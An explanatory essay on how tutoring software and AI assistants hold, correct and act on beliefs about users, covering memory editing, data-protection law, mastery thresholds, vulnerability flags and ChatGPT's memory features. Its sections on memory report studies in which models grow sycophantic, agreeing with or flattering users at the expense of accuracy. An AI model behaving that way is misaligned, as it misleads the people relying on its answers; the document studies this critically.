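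An assistant should also accept corrections about identity at once. It has no better source than the user for their name, religion or gender, and asking for proof would be insulting. Overruling the user on such a matter harms them even if no bad advice follows.

When a user asks an assistant not to mention something, the assistant should comply without changing its estimate of whether that thing is true, because the request makes no claim about the world. A user who says "don't bring up my divorce" may really be divorced.

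Mr Collins already treated preferences differently from knowledge, and one extra question about the student's reason was enough for it to tell a lasting preference from a passing hesitation. In a sample dialogue from Bull's thesis, the software suggests that a student try working out rules from examples. The student replies that this doesn't feel right and gives the reason "I need rules". Mr Collins drops the suggestion and doesn't raise it again. If the student had said only that they weren't confident enough yet, it would have suggested the idea again later.

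An assistant should check a correction before applying it if a mistake could cause harm. If a user deletes an entry about a nut allergy, the assistant should confirm that they meant to. A claim to be over 18 may also need evidence where it gives access to something the service has to keep from children. Harm is unlikely when a user corrects a restaurant preference, so the assistant needn't question it.

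### Should users be able to edit everything?

The main argument against letting students edit their learner model freely is that the system will act on the edited model. A student who deletes a misconception from the model won't get the practice that would have corrected it, and a student who wants to finish homework early has an obvious reason to raise every estimate of their knowledge. A study of 110 children aged 10 to 12 found that they tended to raise the recorded level of their knowledge rather than lower it. Some students don't want this much control. Four of Britland's participants disliked being able to change the model without any challenge, and one worried about losing track of what they had already learned. In earlier research, some students saw editing as cheating.

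But students sometimes have information that the tutor lacks. A student may have just understood a concept, or may know that the last three right answers were guesses. The tutor's estimate can also be too high, as when BKT overestimated the Lisp students. Refusing edits would preserve these errors along with the accurate estimates.

A tutor can also record a student's edit without deleting anything. It can store the edit beside its own estimate, as Mr Collins did, or add it to the list of evidence, as in Kay's accretion representation. It can then use the student's version for now and bring up the disagreement if later answers don't fit. This answers most of the objection when the tutor can ask questions that have right answers.

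The case for letting users edit is stronger for assistants because they usually can't test the user. A company that refused a correction without a test would be choosing its software's guess over the user's own account. Full editing will still lead to some bad advice. A user who deletes "new to investing" because it sounds condescending may get an explanation they can't follow. But they can ask for a simpler one, while a user who can't change a wrong entry has to put up with its effects in every conversation.

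### Following a correction through ChatGPT

Suppose a user's wedding has been called off and they want ChatGPT to stop bringing it up. The wedding appears in the memory summary, in a saved memory, in two old chats, in a budget file they uploaded and in emails from the venue, which ChatGPT can read through Gmail. The user has several ways to respond, and OpenAI describes what each one leaves behind:

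| Action | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references | The chats, file and emails |
| Delete one of the chats | Removes that chat | Possibly the saved memory made from it |
| Delete the saved memory | Stops ChatGPT using it to personalise answers | Mentions in old chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
| Disconnect Gmail | Stops future access to the emails | Chats that have already used them |
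| Turn memory off | Stops ordinary personalisation from memory | The old chats |

"Don't mention this again" may suit someone who just doesn't want a reminder. The label sounds like a guarantee, but OpenAI promises only to reduce references. To remove the wedding completely, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the summary, other chats, archived chats, files and connected apps. Changes can also take time to spread through the system.

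An assistant can relearn a belief that the user has deleted. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. Any assistant that builds its memory from old conversations has this weakness, and so does the method recommended earlier for checking old entries, in which a new model rereads the original evidence. Unless that evidence includes the correction, the new model will again infer from the guest list that the user is getting married.

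The assistant therefore needs to remember that the user rejected the belief. But if the user wanted the subject forgotten, an instruction like "don't mention the cancelled wedding" still keeps a record of it. A broader instruction, such as "don't bring up the user's relationships unless they do", reveals less but also stops the assistant from raising the user's other relationships. The user should be able to choose either instruction, or delete every source of the belief and leave no instruction.

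When a user corrects a belief, the assistant also has to recheck any beliefs it derived from that one. If the user isn't getting married after all, "is saving for a honeymoon" is probably false, and "is looking for a bigger flat" may be false too. The assistant can find and check these entries if it has kept links from each entry to its evidence. If it has kept only sentences, it has to search for related entries and may miss some.

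### What users complain about

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about memory in assistants, mainly ChatGPT's. Several had encountered memories that were wrong or were used where they weren't relevant. One participant, a researcher, found that old questions about combustion kept affecting answers about an unrelated course. Another said the assistant kept revising code to fit the first requirement they had given, so they had to start again in a new conversation. That problem may have come from the conversation itself rather than from stored memory, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues note that participants often confused the two.

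Participants also wanted to know when a memory changed. One asked to be told "what memory was replaced", and another wanted a warning icon and the chance to accept or refuse the update. Some doubted that deletion worked. One was sceptical that a memory deleted on screen would also disappear from the company's database. A delete button cannot remove that doubt, because the screen looks the same whether or not the company keeps a copy.

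Inferences troubled participants differently, because they had never supplied the information and so had no message to take back. One compared being the subject of inferences to "running naked". Others wanted to see what the assistant had inferred and how confident it was, and to be able to delete the inference.

The participants were aged 19 to 27 and mostly well educated, so older or less technical users may have other complaints. One participant complained that ChatGPT announced new memories but never showed which ones it had used. Its Sources list now shows at least some of the memories it used.

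Zhang and colleagues suggest holding new memories until the user approves, edits or rejects them. Reviewing every entry might be tolerable when lists are as short as those Dash and colleagues found, at about 32 entries per user. But people who face regular approval requests may start accepting them unread, and approved entries would then be no better checked than others. Asking only about inferences and about new facts that contradict old ones would reserve the user's attention for the entries most likely to be wrong.

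The move from a list to a summary has made some corrections harder. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Deltarune argues that users can no longer see exactly what ChatGPT remembers or manage it item by item. Another user in the thread had stored details of a business, including its stock and price ranges, and feared that a summary would reduce them to "the user works in jewelry". An OpenAI employee replied that the summary isn't meant to replace saved memories, and some users can still switch back to the old list. These complaints come from a few heavy users, so they don't show how common the problem is. But users who correct a summary have to trust a language model to rewrite it without altering anything else, whereas they know what has changed when they delete one item from a list.

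### What the law requires

The GDPR gives people in the European Union three rights that bear directly on an assistant's memory, and companies normally have a month to respond to a request:

- **Access:** people can get a copy of their personal data, along with any available information about its source if they didn't supply it themselves.
- **Rectification:** they can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own.
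- **Erasure:** they can have data deleted in certain circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs it, or when they withdraw the consent on which its use depended.

A person who claims that data about them are inaccurate can also require the company to restrict its use of the data while it checks the claim. For an assistant, this would mean not using a disputed entry until someone had settled the dispute.

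These rights cover many inferences, because personal data can include opinions about a person. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2017, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that a candidate can't use the right of rectification to correct wrong answers. The script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day, and a wrong answer records that accurately. By the same reasoning, a student could ask to see a tutor's record of their mistakes but couldn't have the mistakes changed to right answers.

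It is less clear when an inference counts as inaccurate. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies a similar law, advises that a recorded opinion may be hard to call inaccurate if the record clearly shows that it is an opinion and whose it is. "The user is anxious" is therefore easier to challenge than "The assistant inferred from three messages in May that the user may be anxious". The second entry is the better one to store, but its careful wording could weaken the user's claim to have it corrected. The user might have to add a statement of disagreement or rely on the right to erasure.

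California's privacy law explicitly mentions inferences that form part of a consumer's profile, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose inferences they generate themselves. The law's right to deletion covers information collected from the consumer, so it may not include inferences.

All these rights work best on beliefs a company has written down. If a language model infers a user's age again in every conversation and stores nothing, the company has no entry to copy, correct or delete. The user can only state their age and hope the model gives the statement more weight than its guess.

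## What happens when the system acts on a wrong belief?

A wrong belief about a student does no harm until it affects a decision. If MATHia estimates a student's chance of having mastered a skill at 0.60 when it should be 0.80, it gives the student another problem, as it would have with the right estimate. A much smaller error, 0.96 instead of 0.94, ends the practice because it crosses the mastery threshold. Similarly, an assistant's wrong entry about a user's taste for quiet restaurants makes no difference if the assistant ignores it when the user asks about a spreadsheet.

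How sure the software should be before it acts depends on the cost of each possible mistake.

### Where should the mastery threshold lie?

Suppose a tutor has to choose between moving a student on now and giving one more set of problems first. As before, L is the probability that the student has mastered the skill. Let M be the cost of advancing a student who isn't ready, and W the cost of needless practice for a student who is. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

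- advance now: (1 − L)M
- practise first: LW

Advancing is cheaper when (1 − L)M < LW. Adding LM to both sides gives M < L(M + W), so the tutor should advance the student when:

L > M / (M + W)

If advancing a student too early is as bad as making them practise a skill they already know, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 implies that advancing too early is 19 times as bad, and 0.99 implies 99 times. Designers who pick a threshold by convention are therefore still judging how bad each mistake is. The same threshold is unlikely to suit every skill, because advancing too early does more damage when the next ten lessons depend on the skill than when the course will soon return to it.

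The formula also assumes that L is accurate. BKT overestimated how well the Lisp students would do on their tests. If only 85% of students with an estimate of 0.95 are ready, the tutor advances students as though M were less than six times W.

### Too much practice, too little, and practice that doesn't work

Beck and Rodrigo looked for needless practice in a tutor that taught scatterplots. By the ninth opportunity to use a skill, surprisingly few of the students still practising it were working toward mastery, and most of the others had already reached it. The researchers thought it debatable whether all this extra practice was wasted or preventable. Some of it is unavoidable, because a student who has just learned a skill has to answer several more questions before the software has enough evidence that they know it.

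Too little practice is harder to spot, because the tutor stops collecting evidence once it moves the student on. Khan Academy, an online learning platform, found signs of it when it required students to answer ten questions in a row correctly. Students who needed more than ten questions to do this were more likely to get the next one wrong than students who got their first ten right.

Some students keep practising a skill without mastering it, which researchers call wheel-spinning. Beck and Gong counted students as wheel-spinning if they hadn't mastered a skill after ten opportunities to practise it. By that definition, it happened in about 31% of the student–skill pairs in the Cognitive Algebra Tutor and 38% in ASSISTments. In the scatterplot tutor, only about 63% of students who attempted at least three problems had mastered the skill by the 15th opportunity, although some of the others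 may have given up earlier.

The tutor may be right that a wheel-spinning student hasn't mastered the skill and still be wrong to assign more problems. The formula above assumes that practice always makes an unready student ready. If it succeeds only with probability r, practising also carries an expected cost of (1 − L)(1 − r)M, and the threshold becomes:

L > rM / (rM + W)

With M at 19 times W, the threshold is 0.95 if practice always works, 0.66 if it works one time in ten, and 0.28 if it works one time in fifty. In the last case, a student with an estimate of 0.3 should stop doing these problems. But advancing an unready student is a poor alternative, so the tutor needs a third option, such as going back to an earlier skill or calling the teacher. It could do this early, since a model using ASSISTments data could distinguish, after only three practice opportunities, students who would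 wheel-spin from those who would eventually succeed.

### One set of parameters for fast and slow learners

Corbett and Anderson had already noticed that shared parameters gave strong students too much practice and weak students too little. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, measured this effect with simulated students, whose true knowledge they could observe. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill at each opportunity, fast learners had a 30% chance, and the groups were otherwise identical. The researchers fitted one BKT model to both groups together, which gave a learning rate of about 10%, and used it to decide when each student had reached the 0.95 mastery threshold.

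They compared this with giving each group its own correct parameters, and with simpler rules that stop after three or five right answers in a row:

| Rule for stopping | Slow learners who stopped without the skill | Fast learners who stopped without the skill | Needless problems, slow | Needless problems, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared BKT | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Separate BKT | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
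| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

Across the two groups, the shared model released about 2.9% of students too early, well within the 5% that a threshold of 0.95 allows. A developer who checked only the overall figure would have found nothing wrong. Even so, the shared model was much fairer than giving everyone the same number of problems. A tutor that did that would have had to assign about 46 needless problems per student to make the gap between the groups as small.

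Using separate parameters for fast and slow learners nearly closed the gap between them, and Doroudi and Brunskill found that the remaining difference was not systematic. Fast learners were more likely than before to move on without learning the skill, but they also did fewer needless problems. Requiring five right answers in a row almost eliminated early release for both groups, but students then did about ten needless problems each.

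Separate parameters did not help when the model was wrong about how students learn. In a second simulation, students improved gradually instead of switching from not knowing to knowing. When they reached the shared BKT model's mastery threshold, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. Separate parameters lowered these figures to 45% and 56%, leaving the gap unchanged. As in the earlier example of gradual learning, BKT's fitted slip rates were implausibly high, this time above 0.4. With a model that assumed gradual learning, both groups had about a 96% chance of answering correctly.

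These results depend on a definition of fairness that requires both groups to reach the same level, however long it takes. In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) define an equitable tutor as one that helps each student learn as much as possible in the least time. By that definition, needless practice for fast learners is also unfair. They propose a version of BKT that adapts to each student during practice, since a tutor doesn't know in advance who learns quickly.

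### When a belief keeps out the evidence against it

MATHia can correct an estimate that is too low, because a student it wrongly rates as weak gets more problems and can answer them correctly. The error is more likely to persist in software that responds to a low estimate by assigning easier work. Almost anyone can get easy problems right, so correct answers are weak evidence that the student knows more than the software estimated.

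Suppose a student knows a skill, but the software estimates the probability of that at only 0.2. With the guess and slip rates from the earlier example, and leaving out the learning step, three right answers would raise the estimate above 0.95. If the software instead assigns easier problems, which half of students without the skill would guess correctly, the student needs eight right answers. If it assigns problems that everyone gets right, no number of right answers would be enough. The student may also learn less from easy work, which can make the software's mistaken belief true.

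One remedy is a probe, a task chosen because its result could overturn the belief. Suppose the software occasionally gives this student a hard problem that 70% of students with the skill solve, but only 5% of those without it. A right answer would raise the estimated probability that the student has the skill from 0.2 to 0.78, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.07. A student who has the skill would fail two such problems in a row only 9% of the time.

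Probes mostly burden students whom the software has correctly judged to lack the skill. If 20% of the students with this estimate have the skill, 82% of the whole group will fail the probe. Those who fail lose time and may lose confidence, so probes should be rare, and the tutor should make clear that the problem is meant to be hard.

If an assistant believes a user prefers quiet restaurants and recommends only those, it learns little from the user's bookings about whether the belief is right. It could include one lively place in a list of five and say why it is there. If the belief is right, the user gets one fewer useful suggestion. Asking may inconvenience the user even less. An assistant should never test a belief about an allergy by suggesting the food.

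### When should an assistant act on an entry?

The mastery formula also works for an assistant if M is the harm from acting on a false entry and W is the harm from ignoring a true one. The same entry can then justify one action but not another. For example, an assistant that is 60% sure a user prefers quiet restaurants might reasonably list those first, since a mistake would do little harm. But it should be at least 80% sure before leaving out every lively place, if doing so when the entry is false would be four times as bad as ignoring the entry when it is true.

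With a nut allergy, by contrast, wrongly ignoring the belief is worse than wrongly acting on it. If serving nuts to an allergic person is 999 times as bad as leaving them out needlessly, the assistant should leave them out when the chance of an allergy is above 0.1%.

For some requests, W is zero because the entry can't improve the answer. If a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the correct answer is no, even if the user learned at school that it is. When W is zero, the threshold is 1, so the assistant should ignore the entry however certain it is that the user holds the belief. Several recent experiments test whether language models ignore such entries.

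### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations between 38 American students and GPT 4.1 Mini. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

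Each model answered without context, with a student's actual conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from them. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
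| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile had a much larger effect than the conversations on three of the models, although it contained less information. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the difference. Some models even became more agreeable after factual conversations that had nothing to do with the user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

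More accurate beliefs about a user didn't significantly change how agreeable the model's advice was, but they did affect its explanations of politics. Students rated how closely explanations of policies matched their own views, both when the model had their conversations as context and when it didn't. Context alone made no significant difference, but when the model had correctly inferred a student's politics, the match was closer by up to half a point on a four-point scale. An accurate belief could do harm here, because a student who asks for an explanation of immigration policy may not want one slanted toward their own opinion.

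The study built profiles with a simple method, and commercial assistants may use better ones. The study's judge, GPT-4o, agreed with most human raters about 82% of the time.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher rates. The researchers gave 18 models short lists of memories with questions that called for an objective answer, and the median model failed on 97.8% of the questions. They had searched for combinations of memories and questions that provoked failure, and they counted a model as failing if any one of three replies was sycophantic, so this figure doesn't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. A more informative result comes from a control in which they removed the memories for five of the models, where the average failure rate on the same questions was about 30%.

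The benchmark also tests whether memories affect unrelated requests. In one example, a user asks how to write an authentic story about a young musician, and the stored memories describe the user's religious objections to modern music. Irrelevant memories influenced the median model's answers on 53% of such questions, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested 30 combinations of models and memory systems for irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

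### Does it make them less accurate?

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, asked factual questions of models whose memory contained a related but misleading remark by the user. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | No memory | Whole past conversation | Seven memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3 | 61.7 | 56.3 to 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1 | 30.6 | 26.0 to 36.0 |

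Here the whole conversation was about as harmful as the extracted memories, so better extraction alone wouldn't solve the problem. For three of the memory systems that Xiang and colleagues examined with Qwen3-8B, just over 60% of all errors occurred after the system had found the relevant memory.

Memory systems sometimes helped on other tasks. When questions called for personal advice, all seven memory systems raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy above the 45.7% it achieved with the whole conversation, and the best reached 55.3%. But all seven lowered DeepSeek's accuracy, which was 60.3% with the whole conversation. On questions where the user's preference conflicted with evidence, such as a favourite laptop with worse specifications, DeepSeek scored 59.7% with the whole conversation and between 0.7% and 84.3% with a memory system, depending on which one it used.

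Errors like these could mislead someone who uses an assistant to learn. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small language models play students and larger ones play teachers. The students learned facts they hadn't known, then answered questions about them. Students whose teachers used a personal history scored 10.5% lower on average than those whose teachers did not. The experiment shows that errors can be passed on, but it doesn't measure how often people would accept them, since a person might be more sceptical than a small language model.

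Even a correct description of a user can distort an answer. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding with questions about other people. One asks what Kevin most likely feels when he receives an unexpected promotion, and the answer is joy, whoever is asking. The researchers removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user's background. They then added profiles of users with either social advantages or disadvantages:

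| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Eleven models became significantly less accurate with at least one kind of profile, GPT-OSS 20B improved, and the other three didn't change significantly. Several of the strongest models did worse for disadvantaged users, but the gap for Claude was less than one question on a 33-question test. The drop from adding any profile was much larger than that gap. All these models are now old, and the pattern may differ in current ones.

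### Does it narrow what they offer?

A user who likes Python for one kind of program may want to consider other languages for another. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that remember a user's preference still offer such alternatives. It paired each of 1,000 preferences from real conversations with a question on the same subject but in a different situation. Six models answered every question ten times under each condition, and another model grouped together the answers that would be equally useful to the user.

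The researchers measured variety by entropy, where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Entropy is 0 when all ten answers to a question are of the same kind and 1 when they are split evenly between two kinds. Averaged over five memory systems, entropy was 34.1% lower than without memory. With memory, all ten answers were of one kind for about 34% of questions, compared with 6% without it. The variety of answers fell most for GPT-6 Sol and least for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

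Giving the models the full history instead made almost no difference on average. In the full history, the preference was surrounded by unrelated conversations, whereas a memory system picks it out and places it next to the question. A stored sentence may also leave out the circumstances in which the preference applied.

Users couldn't easily undo the effect. Asking for diverse answers did little, and rewording the question increased variety but not to the level without memory. Making the sampling more random didn't close the gap either. Users may want some narrowing, since someone who likes Python may well want it again. The experiment used fixed histories, so it didn't test whether choosing from a narrower list strengthens the original memory entry and narrows the next list further.

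### Can an assistant use memory only where it helps?

Hiding more memories from the model reduces harmful uses, but also useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that passed on only memories close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, and irrelevant memories stopped affecting answers. But the models then failed on 97% of questions that needed a memory, up from 20%. When a language model chose the memories instead, it removed some irrelevant ones but hardly reduced sycophancy. A user's mistaken belief about a subject is still relevant to a question about that subject.

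Telling a model to be careful involves a similar trade-off. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek to use memory only where appropriate, its accuracy on questions where preferences conflicted with evidence rose by 31.6 points with the whole conversation as context. But the same instruction lowered its accuracy on personal advice by 13 to 21 points across the settings they tested. Asking "Are you sure?" usually made the answers worse.

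A more selective instruction would distinguish between the ways an assistant can use an entry. The assistant could use "The user believes the Great Wall is visible from space" to help explain why the belief is mistaken, but should not treat it as evidence that the belief is true. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to refine an instruction based on failed answers, and the refined instruction made this kind of distinction. It balanced safety and usefulness better than telling models to ignore memories by default, though most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

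An assistant could also check its reply by comparing it with one written without the user's context, as Jain and colleagues suggest. If the two differ on a fact, or on who was in the wrong, the assistant should check whether anything in the user's history justifies the difference. Writing two replies takes more computing and time, so the check makes most sense where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

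## How should an assistant handle beliefs about a user's vulnerability?

The same answer can help one user and harm another. A suggestion to skip breakfast before a run is harmless to most people but could be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder. Vulnerability is a higher chance of harm. It may be temporary, as it usually is with grief, or lifelong, as with a learning disability. It may also depend on the situation. Someone with gambling debts is more vulnerable than most people when they ask about loans, but not when they ask about grammar.

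In a review of what "vulnerability" means in EU law, Galli and Novelli argue that everyone is vulnerable to some degree when dealing with an AI system, and that the degree depends partly on the system's design. A lonely person, for example, is at more risk from an assistant that encourages them to keep chatting. The entry "User is vulnerable" leaves out how the assistant contributes to the risk. It also leaves out what might harm the user, so it gives no guidance on which answers to change.

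### Warning signs in separate conversations

The main reason to remember signs of vulnerability is that one conversation may not contain enough of them. As OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* points out, a message that seems harmless alone can look more worrying as part of a pattern. Suppose a user mentions on 3 March that they lost their rent money betting, then asks on 20 March how to borrow £500 by tonight. An assistant that has forgotten the first conversation would probably just compare lenders.

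In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user's background affects the safety of advice. They asked three models, including GPT-5, for advice on health and money. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. The same answers averaged about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. The researchers didn't check the ratings against human judgments, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

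In a second experiment, they added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. They chose either the facts that professionals thought most relevant to safety or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap. An assistant with memory could draw on more than five facts, but remembering a vulnerability doesn't ensure that it will respond well. These models already had some of the most relevant facts and still gave answers that the judge considered less safe for vulnerable clients. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) likewise found that models often failed to adapt to a user's profile when given one. Asking them to reason step by step helped, but most still performed too poorly for real use.

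The case against remembering a user's vulnerability is that it risks stigma, exploitation and error. A partner or employer who sees an entry about addiction may treat the user differently, and so may the assistant. Someone who wants to influence the user could exploit a record of their weak points. An entry may also be wrong, and entries about rare conditions usually will be.

### Why most flags are wrong

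Suppose 2% of an assistant's 10,000 users are in crisis. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| All users | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or about 27%, because so few users are in crisis. The odds that a user is in crisis start at 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18, while a right answer in the BKT example multiplied the odds of knowing a skill by only 4.5. If only 0.1% of users were in crisis, fewer than 2% of flags would be right.

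A 27% chance that a user is in crisis can still justify a response. The threshold formula used for memory entries implies that an assistant should act if ignoring a real crisis is more than 2.7 times as bad as responding to a false one. Mentioning a helpline easily meets that condition, but alerting a relative might not, because a false alarm could do lasting damage to the user's privacy or family life.

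Permanent flags make the problem much worse. If the detector screens everyone ten times and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags an unaffected user at least once is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

That is about 3,930 people. Even if the same 200 users stayed in crisis throughout and the detector found them all, only about 5% of the flags would be right.

In practice, the detector's errors probably aren't independent. A crime novelist may trigger it every week, while most users never do. The detector would then falsely flag fewer people than if its errors were independent, but it would flag the novelist repeatedly. An assistant that treated each flag as new evidence would become increasingly certain, wrongly, that the novelist was vulnerable.

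A permanent flag implies that a crisis never ends, just as classic BKT assumes that a learned skill is never forgotten. But BKT still lowers its estimate after a wrong answer, while the flag stays in place however many calm conversations follow. A belief that fades over time fits better. If the gap between the 27% estimate and the 2% base rate halves every week, the estimate falls to 14% after one week and below 4% after four.

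### What ChatGPT remembered about health

An assistant's ordinary memory can record vulnerability without any detector, because people tell assistants about their health. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their histories in February 2026. A language model classified the health information in each conversation and scored its privacy risk from 1 to 5. About 21% of conversations contained personal health data. Most of this data was low-risk, such as diet or age, but 3.6% of all conversations scored 4 or 5, for details such as a named hospital or a stigmatised condition.

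Zaman and Hoque also found 7,051 memory entries belonging to 766 of these users. Like Dash and colleagues, they searched the message before each entry for a request to remember something, this time in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They found no such request for over 95% of entries, almost the same share as in the earlier study.

These results conflict with OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, which says ChatGPT is trained not to remember health details unless the user explicitly asks. The classifier scored 1,291 entries as containing at least some personal health information, but only about 327 entries of any kind followed a request. Even if every request had concerned health, ChatGPT would have saved at least 964 of the health entries without being asked, though many were low-risk. OpenAI's current memory help page is more cautious and warns that sensitive information can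 appear in memory if the user shares it.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnoses, but they didn't count how often this happened. One of their examples is a memory entry describing a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough" and an evening fever. The entry has no date, so it will mislead the assistant once the user recovers. But it lists symptoms rather than a diagnosis, and the paper doesn't show the message it came from. To protect privacy, the researchers also had a language model replace identifying details in their examples with invented ones.

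The counts don't suggest that the most sensitive material is more common in memory entries than in conversations. Symptoms were the main disclosure in 16% of conversations with health data but in only 4% of memory entries with health data. The share with one of the two highest risk scores was 3.6% for both. But some users still had sensitive, undated entries, such as one about treatment for opioid addiction.

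The paper also reports that 41% of memory entries disclosed health information, but this figure is probably too high. Most of those disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation. The classifier also gave more than half of these entries a risk score of 1, which is supposed to mean they contain no personal health data.

The classifier's instructions may have inflated the other figures too. It had to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's unless the user said otherwise, so it could count a child's rash as the parent's. Human reviewers judged the classifier correct in 94% of 200 cases, but they applied the same rules, so their check didn't test that assumption. The data come only from ChatGPT's older saved list, and from people who knew how to export their records. ChatGPT's newer memory may handle health differently.

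Among other assistants, Claude doesn't store health information by default, while Gemini may use it.

### Safety notes that stay on when memory is off

ChatGPT can carry warning signs between conversations separately from its memory feature. According to OpenAI, turning memory off doesn't disable "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations". These uses also continue in temporary chats, which otherwise don't create memories.

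OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes that a specially trained model can write when a conversation contains signs of possible suicide, self-harm or violence toward others. OpenAI keeps each note for a limited, unspecified time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. The notes are not meant for personalisation. If a later request looks more dangerous in light of a note, ChatGPT may refuse to give details, try to calm the situation or suggest safer alternatives. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note and how long to consider it.

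OpenAI tested the system on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many dangerous responses remain. A 39% improvement could take the rate of safe responses from 20% to 28%, or from 70% to 97%.

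The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. In ordinary chats, people had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. That is reassuring about the effect on most users, but OpenAI doesn't report how many people wrongly have a note written about them. Neither page describes a way for users to see or dispute a note about themselves.

Waiting for a pattern reduces false alarms. If the detector in the earlier example had to flag two separate conversations before flagging a user, and its errors were independent, it would catch 162 of the 200 users in crisis and wrongly flag only about 25 others. About 87% of the users it flagged would be in crisis. But waiting for a second conversation would do nothing for someone who disclosed a crisis for the first time.

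ChatGPT's alerts to parents seem to have a similar weakness. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's media advocacy group. Testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour on new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. All four alerts they did receive concerned accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, but the testers also saw failures after those first hours. A later study by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate also found alerts inconsistent, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

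An assistant should therefore respond to a clear disclosure at once and save the slower judgment for weak signs that could have many explanations. Responding within the conversation doesn't require memory. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that training with advice from more than 170 mental health experts reduced inadequate responses by 65–80%.

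### Age is easier to check

ChatGPT also estimates whether each user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how their use changes over time. If it predicts the user is a minor, ChatGPT limits content such as violent role play and unhealthy dieting advice. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI defaults to the safer version.

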